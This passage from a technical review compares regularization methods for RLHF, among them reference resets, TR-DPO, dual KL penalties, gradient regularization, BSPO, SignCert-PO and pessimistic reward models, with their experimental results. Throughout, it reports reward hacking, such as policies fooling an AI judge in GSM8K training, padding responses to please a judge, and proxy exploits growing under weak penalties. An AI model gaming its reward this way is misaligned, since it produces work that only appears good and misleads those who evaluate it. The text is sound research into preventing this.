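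Ackermann and colleagues argue that if resets worked mainly by weakening the penalty, a smaller or declining β would do equally well, and in their experiment neither did. This is good evidence against that explanation for summarization with a learned reward model, but it leaves the question open for reasoning tasks, where they did not compare resets with a weaker penalty.

#### Easier rounds

Huang and colleagues, who analyzed coverage collapse, offer a third explanation. With a fixed reference, a policy can approach the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. In their worst-case problem, a penalty that weak takes effect only after the best response has become extremely unlikely. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps the policy close to a reference that still produces good responses and makes each round easy to solve. The small improvements from each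 round add up until the policy reaches the maximum reward. In a simulation of a modified version of the problem, with a reset every 100 steps, coverage of the best response kept improving, without the long plateau that occurred with a fixed reference.

The maximum in this theory is the maximum of whatever reward the algorithm receives, so if an exploit earns the highest proxy reward, resets make training more likely to reach it. Both this theory and the idea that the penalty comes to dominate can explain faster progress on the proxy. Of the three explanations, only flatness addresses why the gold reward was higher at a similar proxy reward.

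### Where resets did not help

Resets made no real difference with the larger Qwen model in the summarization table. They also did little on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each AlpacaFarm run early, based on the win rate on training prompts. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

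| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

These runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps, which left little time for several long rounds. For the middle size, the researchers ran the whole process three times, including reward model training. The win rate averaged 30.4% with a fixed reference and 30.6% with resets. Resets did better only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This doesn't fit well with the idea that resets work by protecting against an inaccurate proxy, though three repetitions are too few to say much.

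The policy's quality at the time of a reset also matters. *ARMOR*, a method that trains on samples from an "anchor" model alongside the policy's own, reached a higher peak when the anchor was reset every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it stayed fixed. In another test, ARMOR started either from a run's best checkpoint, at step 140, or from one at step 200, after performance had dropped. Both ARMOR runs improved, but the one with the better starting anchor ended markedly higher. A developer who resets on a fixed schedule, without a held-out measure of quality, could easily reset after performance has dropped.

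Some developers use a periodically reset reference only to slow the policy's change. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning in fewer tokens. If the policy changes too fast under this reward, it learns to end its responses early and forgets how to reason. A penalty for moving away from the reference keeps updates small, much as a trust region does, and the resets allow responses to keep getting shorter.

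An older method, Elastic Reset, moves the policy instead of the reference. Ackermann and colleagues describe it as keeping a running average of the policy's weights, periodically replacing the policy with that average, and restarting the average from the initial model. This repeatedly pulls the policy back toward its starting point, whereas a reference reset keeps all the policy's movement so far.

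### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied moving references to DPO. They call the result Trust Region DPO, or TR-DPO. It has two versions:

- A *hard update* replaces the reference with the policy every τ (tau) steps.
- A *soft update* blends the two networks' weights at every step, so that the new reference is α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

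TR-DPO is meant to address a known flaw in DPO. Training should make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, but the probabilities of both usually fall. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, about which the comparisons contain no information. As the gap between the two responses grows, the loss function becomes flatter, which TR-DPO's developers think makes this drift hard to reverse. Setting the reference to the current policy returns the measured gap to zero and restores the loss function's curvature. In a toy problem run with 100 random seeds, DPO shifted some probability to sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of such sequences.

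At its optimum, DPO makes the log-probability gap between two responses, measured relative to the reference, equal to the difference in their rewards divided by β. After a reset, training on the same comparisons adds that amount to the gap again, so the effect of any label errors is also added again in each round.

In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, frequent updates did harm. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with those of ordinary DPO.

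| Reference update | TR-DPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, every 64 steps | 30.4% | 59.6% |
| Hard, every 128 steps | 36.8% | 49.8% |
| Hard, every 256 steps | 42.4% | 44.8% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 46.6% | 41.2% |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 19.0% | 75.4% |

The best settings beat DPO by only 27 summaries out of 500, or about 1.3 standard errors, although the researchers report that these settings passed a statistical test. The losses at the other extreme are far too large to be due to chance. The soft updates are puzzling because, if the blending happens at every step, only 1% of the original reference remains after five steps at α = 0.6, so the reference should follow the policy even more closely than in the worst hard setting.

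Gains were larger with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4. Starting from the base version of Llama 3, the win rate adjusted for answer length was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. Starting from the instruction-tuned version, it was 40.3% with DPO, 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The DPO scores come from an earlier paper whose setup the researchers reproduced. For these runs they used α = 0.8 and τ = 32, close to the settings that had failed on the Reddit posts. An update rate that works for one model and dataset can therefore fail for another.

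Gorbatovski and colleagues also examined overoptimization by varying β and plotting quality against KL from the original model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO were rated about equally. At higher KL, DPO's ratings fell while TR-DPO's held up better and reached a higher peak. Lowering β for ordinary DPO did not produce the same result.

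An independent comparison by Ackermann and colleagues was less favorable to TR-DPO. In their summarization experiment, it did slightly worse than DPO with both Pythia models (45.5% against 45.9%, and 66.6% against 68.0%) and slightly better with both Qwen models. They suggest that resets help less here because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

### A penalty toward two policies at once

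He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the initial policy π₀ in the objective for the whole run and add the current policy π_t as a second reference. (This is a different team from the one behind *GARDO*.) Each update maximizes

E[A] − β · ( α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t) )

where A is the advantage and α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two policies. Here α = 1 gives an ordinary reference penalty and α = 0 a purely per-step one.

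Both KL terms average log-probabilities over the same policy π, so they combine into a single KL from a mixture:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. With α = 0.5, a response with a probability of 0.0001 under the initial policy and 0.01 under the current one has a weight of 0.001 before rescaling. An ordinary average would give it about 0.005. The geometric mixture therefore gives less weight to responses that were rare at the start.

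#### Where the updates lead

The optimum of each update is the mixture tilted by the advantage, which is the combined update from the section on early stopping in different notation:

π_{t+1} ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp( A/β )

The advantage is the reward minus a constant for each prompt, and rescaling removes that constant, so r can replace A. If the reward stays fixed and the policy has stopped changing, π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Dividing both sides by π^(1−α) gives

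π^α ∝ π₀^α · exp( r/β ), and therefore π ∝ π₀ · exp( r/(αβ) )

This is the optimum for an ordinary penalty toward the initial policy with coefficient αβ. The second KL term has no effect on the destination beyond this weakening. It determines how quickly the policy gets there. Starting from π₀, the policy after t updates is π₀ tilted by exp(c_t · r), with

c_t = ( 1 − (1 − α)^t ) / (αβ)

At α = 0.1, the policy covers half the distance, measured by c_t, in about 7 exact updates and 90% in about 22.

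He et al. argue that PPO with a reference penalty confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the initial policy and one around the current policy, and that this overlap shrinks during training. They argue that the dual penalty lets the policy reach high-reward responses outside the overlap. But when the dual penalty is optimized exactly, every policy along its path is also the optimum for an ordinary penalty of some strength. Any advantage must therefore come from the approximate optimizer or from a better choice of strength, as with resets.

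#### PPO and Dual-PPO

The first experiment trained Qwen2-7B to be helpful in conversation, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to score its answers during training. Dual-PPO replaces PPO's clipping with the dual penalty, and Dual-PPO-Clip uses both.

| Method | Coefficients | Strength toward π₀ | Wins over initial model | Wins over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | β = 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.9% | |
| Dual-PPO | α = 0.3, β = 0.02 | 0.006 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
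| Dual-PPO-Clip | α = 0.9, β = 0.01 | 0.009 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

By the formula above, the dual methods' penalty toward the initial policy was three to five times weaker than PPO's. The search for PPO's coefficient covered only values from 0.01 to 0.1, which excludes values as low as 0.006 or 0.009. The dual methods also used a learning rate three times as high and made one pass over each batch instead of four. The weaker penalty might explain much of the difference.

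The judge in this table is the same model that supplied the training reward. A higher win rate therefore shows that the dual methods were better at maximizing the proxy, which could include exploiting it.

Reversing the per-step KL to put the current policy first, as in TRPO, made training steadier but consistently lowered the final reward across three seeds.

#### DAR

The main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces reinforcement learning updates with weighted supervised fine-tuning. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to

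( π₀(y|x)/π_t(y|x) )^α · exp( A/β )

with the weight capped at 20. The first factor shrinks as a response becomes more likely than it was under the initial policy, and the second grows with the advantage, measured in standard deviations.

With the main experiments' settings, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the cap has a large effect. A response only 0.15 standard deviations above average has an advantage factor of 20, and one 0.15 below average has a factor of 0.05. DAR therefore comes close to a filter that copies above-average responses and ignores the rest. For a response one standard deviation above average, the first factor brings the weight below the cap only after the response's log-probability has risen by 170 nats. If the code follows the printed formula, the initial policy has little influence on the best-scoring responses, and the theory of the dual penalty describes the method only loosely.

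DAR nevertheless produced the highest average win rates over the initial model. The table averages win rates across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness for two setups, each with its own base model, training judge and final judge.

| Method | Qwen2-7B, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, judged by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% |
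| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% |

RLOO is a simpler relative of PPO that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. In the first setup, most of DAR's lead came from summarization, where it won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint, so they do not show whether quality declined later.

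Part of the gain comes from the regression step. When the researchers optimized the same dual objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed during training. The weaker penalty may not explain all of the gain. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter learned reward model, DAR used much stronger settings, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, and still had the best AlpacaEval 2 score. Its length-adjusted win rate over the initial model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO.

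The researchers also plotted reward against KL, and DAR earned more reward at each KL level. But they measured DAR's KL from the mixture and the other methods' KL from the initial policy. With α = 0.1, the mixture is mostly the current policy, so DAR's KL would look small even after the policy had moved far from the initial policy.

#### Removing the initial policy

He and colleagues then varied α with β fixed at 0.05. Lowering α steadily raised the score but also made responses longer. At α = 0, where only the per-step penalty remained, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker. The researchers call this reward hacking. The formula for the stationary point predicts such a problem, because αβ is then zero and the policy can keep moving toward whatever the judge rewards. At α = 0.1, a small pull toward the initial policy prevented the worst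 of it. But responses had begun to lengthen before α reached zero, so some of the higher scores at low α may also reflect a bias in the judge toward longer responses.

All the scores for the dual penalty and DAR come from AI judges. The researchers checked the training judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, against existing human preference labels, and its scores matched the labels 73% to 75% of the time. That leaves considerable room for a policy to score well without producing responses people prefer. The paper reports no human comparison of the trained models.

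## Regularizers that target unreliable rewards

A reference penalty uses distance from the reference policy to approximate error in the proxy reward, but the error doesn't always grow with distance. Several recent methods instead try to estimate where the proxy is unreliable and restrain the policy only there. They base these estimates on the shape of the proxy reward, the reward model's training data, its weights, or the range of rewards consistent with the same data.

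### Gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns the link between flat optima and accurate rewards, which might explain the benefit of reference resets, into an explicit penalty. Ideally, the objective would subtract the proxy's error on the policy's current responses, but measuring that error would take new human comparisons throughout training. The method subtracts the squared size of the gradient instead:

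J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ stands for the policy's weights, J for the expected proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty.

#### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Penalizing the gradient favors flat maxima, where similar responses rarely get very different proxy scores, as the section on moving references explained. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a large difference between their proxy scores points to an error in the proxy.

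Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for this last step. Suppose two responses are similar enough that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 88%. If such pairs make up a share P of all pairs that the policy generates, the proxy's average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

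2 · (0.88 − 0.62)² · P

or about 0.013 nats when P is 10%. This is a lower bound on the error. Removing the sharp pairs removes one known source of error, but it does not limit the error from other sources.

The earlier steps of the proof need stronger assumptions. Actions must be continuous, the random noise must be Gaussian with a fixed size, and the proxy's slope must change smoothly from one action to the next. Applying the argument to language models would also require some measure of similarity in meaning. Mathematics would still be difficult, because a correct solution and an incorrect one can differ by one digit.

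#### The finite-difference update

Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. The method estimates it from two ordinary gradients of the training loss, which is the negative of the reward:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily by ε · g₁, a small step toward lower reward, and compute the gradient g₂ there using the same responses.
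3. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference (g₂ − g₁)/ε points in the direction where the gradient grows fastest, so the update moves away from steep regions. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001. Because they were equal, the two g₁ terms cancel and the update uses only g₂.

The method adds little training time because it generates no new responses. In one setup, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating a batch took 7.4 seconds.

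#### Results with a judge and with rules

The researchers tested the method on AlpacaFarm and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For GSM8K, the reward came either from rules that checked the final answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracy for GSM8K.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | Reference penalty | Gradient regularization |
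|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Compared with training without it, the reference penalty raised the larger model's accuracy by 54 percentage points when an AI judge supplied the reward, but lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when rules did. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and ended up far less accurate than it started. The rules were much harder to fool, so the penalty had little to protect against, and it held back the smaller model, which started at 3% accuracy and needed to change a great deal.

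Gradient regularization did best in every row, including those with rule-based rewards. The rules awarded up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. Without regularization, the smaller model earned close to the maximum formatting reward but sacrificed accuracy. With regularization, its formatting was slightly worse, but it gave more correct answers. The improvement may come less from avoiding inaccurate rewards than from more stable optimization, which would help with any reward.

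The researchers did limited tuning for the comparison between gradient regularization and the reference penalty. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they tried only two values of β and one of γ. On GSM8K they reused β = 0.05 from the earlier experiments, so a smaller β might have done less harm with rule-based rewards. Gradient regularization also ran at a higher learning rate, which suited it better. On AlpacaFarm with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they tuned β more thoroughly and repeated the whole process three times. Gradient regularization had an average win rate of 32.6%, compared with 30.4% for the reference penalty.

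All these runs made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. The experiments therefore did not test whether a per-step trust region would have prevented the collapse against the judge, or whether adding one to gradient regularization would have helped.

Results on summarization are mixed. With strong regularization, the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences between the policy's responses better than it had at the start of training, which did not happen with a reference penalty or with resets. But in tests of implementation choices with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best win rate was 58.4%, below the 62.2% with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets in the main summarization experiment. Those tests used one seed each and may have differed from the main experiment in other settings. The details also mattered, since perturbing all the weights in step 2, instead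 of leaving out the input and output layers, lowered the win rate from 58.4% to 49.1% at the same γ.

### Staying where the reward model has data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also start from the idea that a reward model is most accurate near its training data, but they model that data directly by adding a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the model's training responses. A token is *supported* if this output gives it a probability above zero in its context, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

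They tested the premise on responses collected during training, pairing each with a response from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) changes PPO's value network, which predicts the future reward from each point in a response. After an unsupported token, the network learns to predict the lowest possible return, regardless of the reward model's score. This lowers the token's advantage, so PPO makes the token less likely. BSPO does not penalize supported tokens, however much their probability rises. In its exact form, the procedure improves the policy's proxy reward at every step until it reaches the supported policy with the highest proxy reward, which may not have the highest true reward.

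The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO at all three proxy sizes, while most alternatives eventually overoptimized. With a reference penalty, the gold reward rose reliably only near the initial policy at each of several penalty strengths, whereas BSPO kept improving at larger KL. In the runs that overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as quality fell, which is consistent with those tokens causing the decline but does not prove it.

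BSPO cannot help with errors inside the training data. If a tenth of the compared answers opened with a bulleted summary and people slightly overrated them, every token of such an answer would count as supported, and the policy could use bullets every time without penalty. A reference penalty would at least penalize the change. A response can also be unfamiliar even when each of its tokens is supported, since the test applies to one token at a time. And neural networks rarely predict a probability of exactly zero, so developers have to choose a threshold below which a token counts as unsupported.

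### Discounting updates that could change sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on a narrower kind of error, in which the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong. This is the worst mistake a reward model can make, because the sign decides the direction of the update. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), estimates how easily the sign could be wrong for each response.

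The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w · h plus a constant, where h is a list of numbers (features) that represents the response and w is a list of weights. If h̄ is the average of the features over the group of responses to a prompt, the advantage of response j is A_j = w · (h_j − h̄). The smallest change to w that could reverse its sign has size

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Δ_j is small when the response scored close to the group average or has features that are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO assumes that w could be wrong by up to ε in the worst direction for that response, and replaces the advantage with A_j · (1 − ε/Δ_j). The next table shows the effect with ε = 0.5.

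| Original advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| +1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

When Δ is below ε, the method reverses the update rather than just ignoring the doubtful response. The training program sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of responses falls below it. That share was 40% in the main experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

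#### Comparison with the reference penalty and BSPO

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO, which includes a reference penalty, with a GRPO variant that used only that penalty and with their own implementation of BSPO. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a gold model.

| Task and model | Before training | Reference penalty | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
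| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

On summaries, BSPO beat the reference penalty with the two smaller models but clearly lost to it with the two larger ones, so the advantage Dai and colleagues found does not hold in every setup. SignCert-PO had the best score in five of six rows, although two of its leads over the reference penalty or the untrained model are only 1 to 3 points.

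SignCert-PO's largest lead, 39 points with the smallest Pythia model, comes mostly from avoiding a decline late in training. The run with only a reference penalty reached 55.8% at its best point, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer who could reliably tell when to stop training would therefore have gained about 6 points from the method.

The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The researchers tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, but none between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues ran a summarization experiment with the same model and gold model, and a fixed reference with β tuned between 0.03 and 0.08 reached 62.2%. Their proxy was trained on more than twice as many comparisons, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a coefficient in the untested range might have done much better than 21.0%.

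SignCert-PO still needs a reference penalty. In a sweep with the same Pythia model, the gold reward collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, adding SignCert-PO raised both the win rate and the gold reward. The method therefore widens the range of workable coefficients.

#### What the sign test detects

Most of the benefit seems to come from how SignCert-PO treats near-ties. Responses with high and low weights differed strongly in the size of their advantage, but much less in their distance from the average features. A simplified version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, keeping about 85% of SignCert-PO's improvement over the reference penalty alone. This points to a weakness, because an exploit that the reward model scores far above everything else has a large advantage, and SignCert-PO treats the update as safe unless the exploit's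 features are also very unusual.

The sign is certified only against changes to the reward model's last layer. Smaller changes elsewhere in the model could flip it, and the calculation does not test whether the original sign was right. Still, responses with a larger Δ tended to keep their sign when the researchers added random noise to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

The share of responses below ε needs careful tuning. For the smallest Pythia model, the win rate rose from 20.3% at a share of 10% to 60.0% at 40%, then fell to 53.4% at 50%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was highest at 10% and fell steadily as the share grew. In both cases, a larger share kept the proxy more accurate on the policy's responses, so a developer who looked only at proxy accuracy would have chosen too large a share. The researchers chose the settings for every method by the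 gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

In single runs, more comparison data reduced the benefit of SignCert-PO, though not smoothly. With five times as many comparisons, the win rate was 68.0% with SignCert-PO at its best setting and 63.3% without it. With twenty times as many, when the reward model may have overfitted, SignCert-PO did worse than the reference penalty alone, at 56.1% against 64.1%.

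### Pessimistic reward models

Another approach lowers the proxy's scores where they are uncertain, then trains the policy to maximize the adjusted scores. A simple version scores each response with several reward models and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement. It fails when all the models overrate the same response. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, training the smallest Pythia model this way against three reward models lowered its win rate from 15.7% to 6.1%. Larger reward models did not help.

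*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* introduces Pessimistic Reward Fine-Tuning (PET), which searches for overrated responses and corrects them before policy training begins. It starts with an ordinary reward model r and adjusts it to minimize

( average r of best-of-64 responses − average r of reference responses ) + λ · ( prediction loss on human comparisons )

The best-of-64 responses are most likely to exploit the current reward model. Fine-tuning lowers their scores, the adjusted model is used to pick new ones, and the process repeats. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. Lowering the score of a kind of answer that people often preferred makes the model predict those comparisons less accurately, so the term discourages it, but nothing prevents a high score from falling if no comparison supports it.

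The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts using PPO, and a 32-billion-parameter judge compared the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward model | With reference penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% win rate at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

Removing the reference penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained with the pessimistic model, even though the latter moved 114 nats from the reference. This is good evidence that a large distance is not harmful in itself. However, PET barely improved the summaries, since its 40.8% is only 0.6 points above the result for the ordinary reward model with a penalty. The gain was larger on a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the true reward was known. The average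 probability of positive sentiment was 98.3% with PET and no penalty, compared with 91.8% for PPO with the ordinary reward and a penalty.

PET's theoretical guarantee covers best-of-n policies. If the comparisons cover a good best-of-n policy well, and the reward model can represent the true reward, the best-of-n policy chosen with the pessimistic reward will be nearly as good. But a best-of-64 policy is at most about 3.2 nats from the model that generates the candidates, so a PPO policy at 114 nats is well outside the guarantee. PPO might find exploits that never appear among 64 samples. Any such exploits were not severe enough to ruin these runs, but the runs used small models and two fairly simple tasks.

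### Robustness to regret

Wang and colleagues, also discussed in the section on fixed references, argue that one pessimistic method, *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), is too conservative. They consider every reward function whose scores for a prompt's responses differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. DRO picks the policy whose worst-case reward across these functions is highest. They propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy under the same reward function.

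The two criteria treat the proxy's ranking differently. For a policy π, the worst-case reward is the average proxy reward minus δ times the probability of the most likely response. Standard DRO therefore spreads probability out, even between responses that the proxy ranks differently. The worst-case regret is

δ + max_i ( r_i − δ · π_i ) − Σ_i π_i · r_i

where r_i is the proxy reward of response i. Minimizing it keeps more probability on higher-scoring responses, and the policy becomes uniform only as δ grows without limit.

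The three-response example from the section on early stopping shows when this helps. The proxy rewards are 2 for the exploit, 1 for the sound answer and 0 for the weak one. With δ = 2, standard DRO gives the exploit and the sound answer 50% each, and the regret criterion gives them 75% and 25%. If the exploit's proxy reward were accurate, the regret criterion would be better, with an average reward of 1.75 instead of 1.5. But the exploit's true reward is −1, so the regret criterion yields −0.5 and standard DRO yields 0. At every δ, the exploit remains the most likely response under the regret criterion, and the average true reward stays below zero. A reference penalty reached 0.51 because it accounts for how rare the exploit was to begin with, which neither robust criterion does.

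The method trains a policy with GRPO and adds a bonus to the proxy reward. The bonus is largest for responses with a high score and a low current probability, which keeps the policy from converging on a single response too soon. A newly discovered exploit also has a high score and a low probability, so the bonus would reinforce it until it became common.

The method has no reference penalty, but it uses KL divergence from the reference to set the budget δ. The budget grows in proportion to the divergence because the proxy is assumed to become less accurate as the policy drifts. The divergence therefore determines how much the policy hedges, but does not directly limit how far it can drift. In the main experiment, the highest gold reward during training was 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard DRO. These figures support the claim that standard DRO is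 too pessimistic. Because they are peaks, they do not show how much quality each method lost afterward.

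## Training against programmatic verifiers

Many developers who train models on mathematics and code have removed the reference penalty but still limit the size of each policy update. Their reward comes from a program that checks a final answer or runs tests, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. They also expect the policy to move far from its starting point. But programmatic verifiers also accept some wrong answers, and training can make those answers more common.

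### Why developers removed the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that several later projects adopted, trains a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. The developers chose this rule because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. They removed the KL term because a model that learns to reason at length can diverge a great deal from the initial model, and in their view restricting this divergence "is not necessary".

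This explains why a penalty might hold the model back, but it does not show that removing it is safe or even useful. The developers added their techniques one at a time and raised the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, but they did not separately measure the effect of removing the penalty.

The argument from distance is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Solving the problem every time requires a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the reference, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time. Real training produces far more divergence because it also changes the wording and length of responses, which adds to the penalty without raising the reward. The penalty may therefore slow training more than it limits the accuracy training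 can eventually reach.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct final answers. They compared subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, adding a KL term to the loss, and using neither. Training with neither was the most stable and gave the highest average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks. It also saved computation and left one less setting to tune. These results concern accuracy, not exploitation, but they suggest that a policy can train without a KL penalty or loss term and keep its general knowledge. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

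Other developers give various reasons for omitting the KL penalty. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model, excludes it from training on reasoning tasks without explaining why, and its successor *GLM-5* (2026) removes it to speed up improvement. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems by running code, follows *DAPO*. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, omits it because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. Lambert reports that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's general explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

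DeepSeek kept the penalty, but in R1 it was weak (β = 0.001). *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical blog post, reports that DeepSeek corrected GRPO's KL estimator for the later V3.2 model, because the standard estimator can produce unbounded gradients when a token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference.

In the section on moving references, one token was 100,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. The correct gradient raises that token's log-probability with a weight of about 11.5β, but the standard estimator, when differentiated as part of the loss, gives a weight of about 100,000β. At β = 0.001, the estimator's weight is about 100, while a typical advantage is around 1. The estimator may cause some of the instability that developers have blamed on the reference penalty.

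### What still limits each step

Most of these recipes restrain the policy relative to the sampling policy.

| Recipe | Reference penalty | Limit on each step |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | Clipping of ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28 |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Clipping outside 0.8 to 1.2, with one policy update per batch |
| *AgentMath* and *Aryabhata 2* | None | Clipping with a higher upper limit, as in *DAPO* |
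| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | None | Clipping outside 0.8 to 1.28, and a mask for mismatched tokens |
| Kimi, as described by Lambert | None | A mask for tokens whose log-ratio is outside an interval |
| *Scaling Up RL* | β = 0.0001, with resets | Clipping with a higher upper limit, as in *DAPO* |

*DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28 because early runs lost variety, with nearly identical responses to some prompts. Clipping restricts rare tokens most, and the tokens that reached the upper limit in these runs had an average probability below 0.2. Raising the limit kept responses more varied, and the AIME score rose from 36% to 38% when this change was added.

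Rare exploits can also grow faster under the higher limit. The exploit in the earlier example, which starts at 0.1% and grows as fast as clipping allows, would pass 50% after 26 rounds instead of 35.

In some of these recipes, clipping has no effect. Hu and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per batch and updated the policy once, so every ratio was exactly 1 when they computed the gradient. They found that this worked better than several updates per batch. *GLM-5* describes its reasoning stage as "entirely on-policy", which suggests that clipping was inactive there too. Its mask addresses the mismatch between the generation and training programs by discarding any token whose probabilities under the two programs differ by more than a factor of two.

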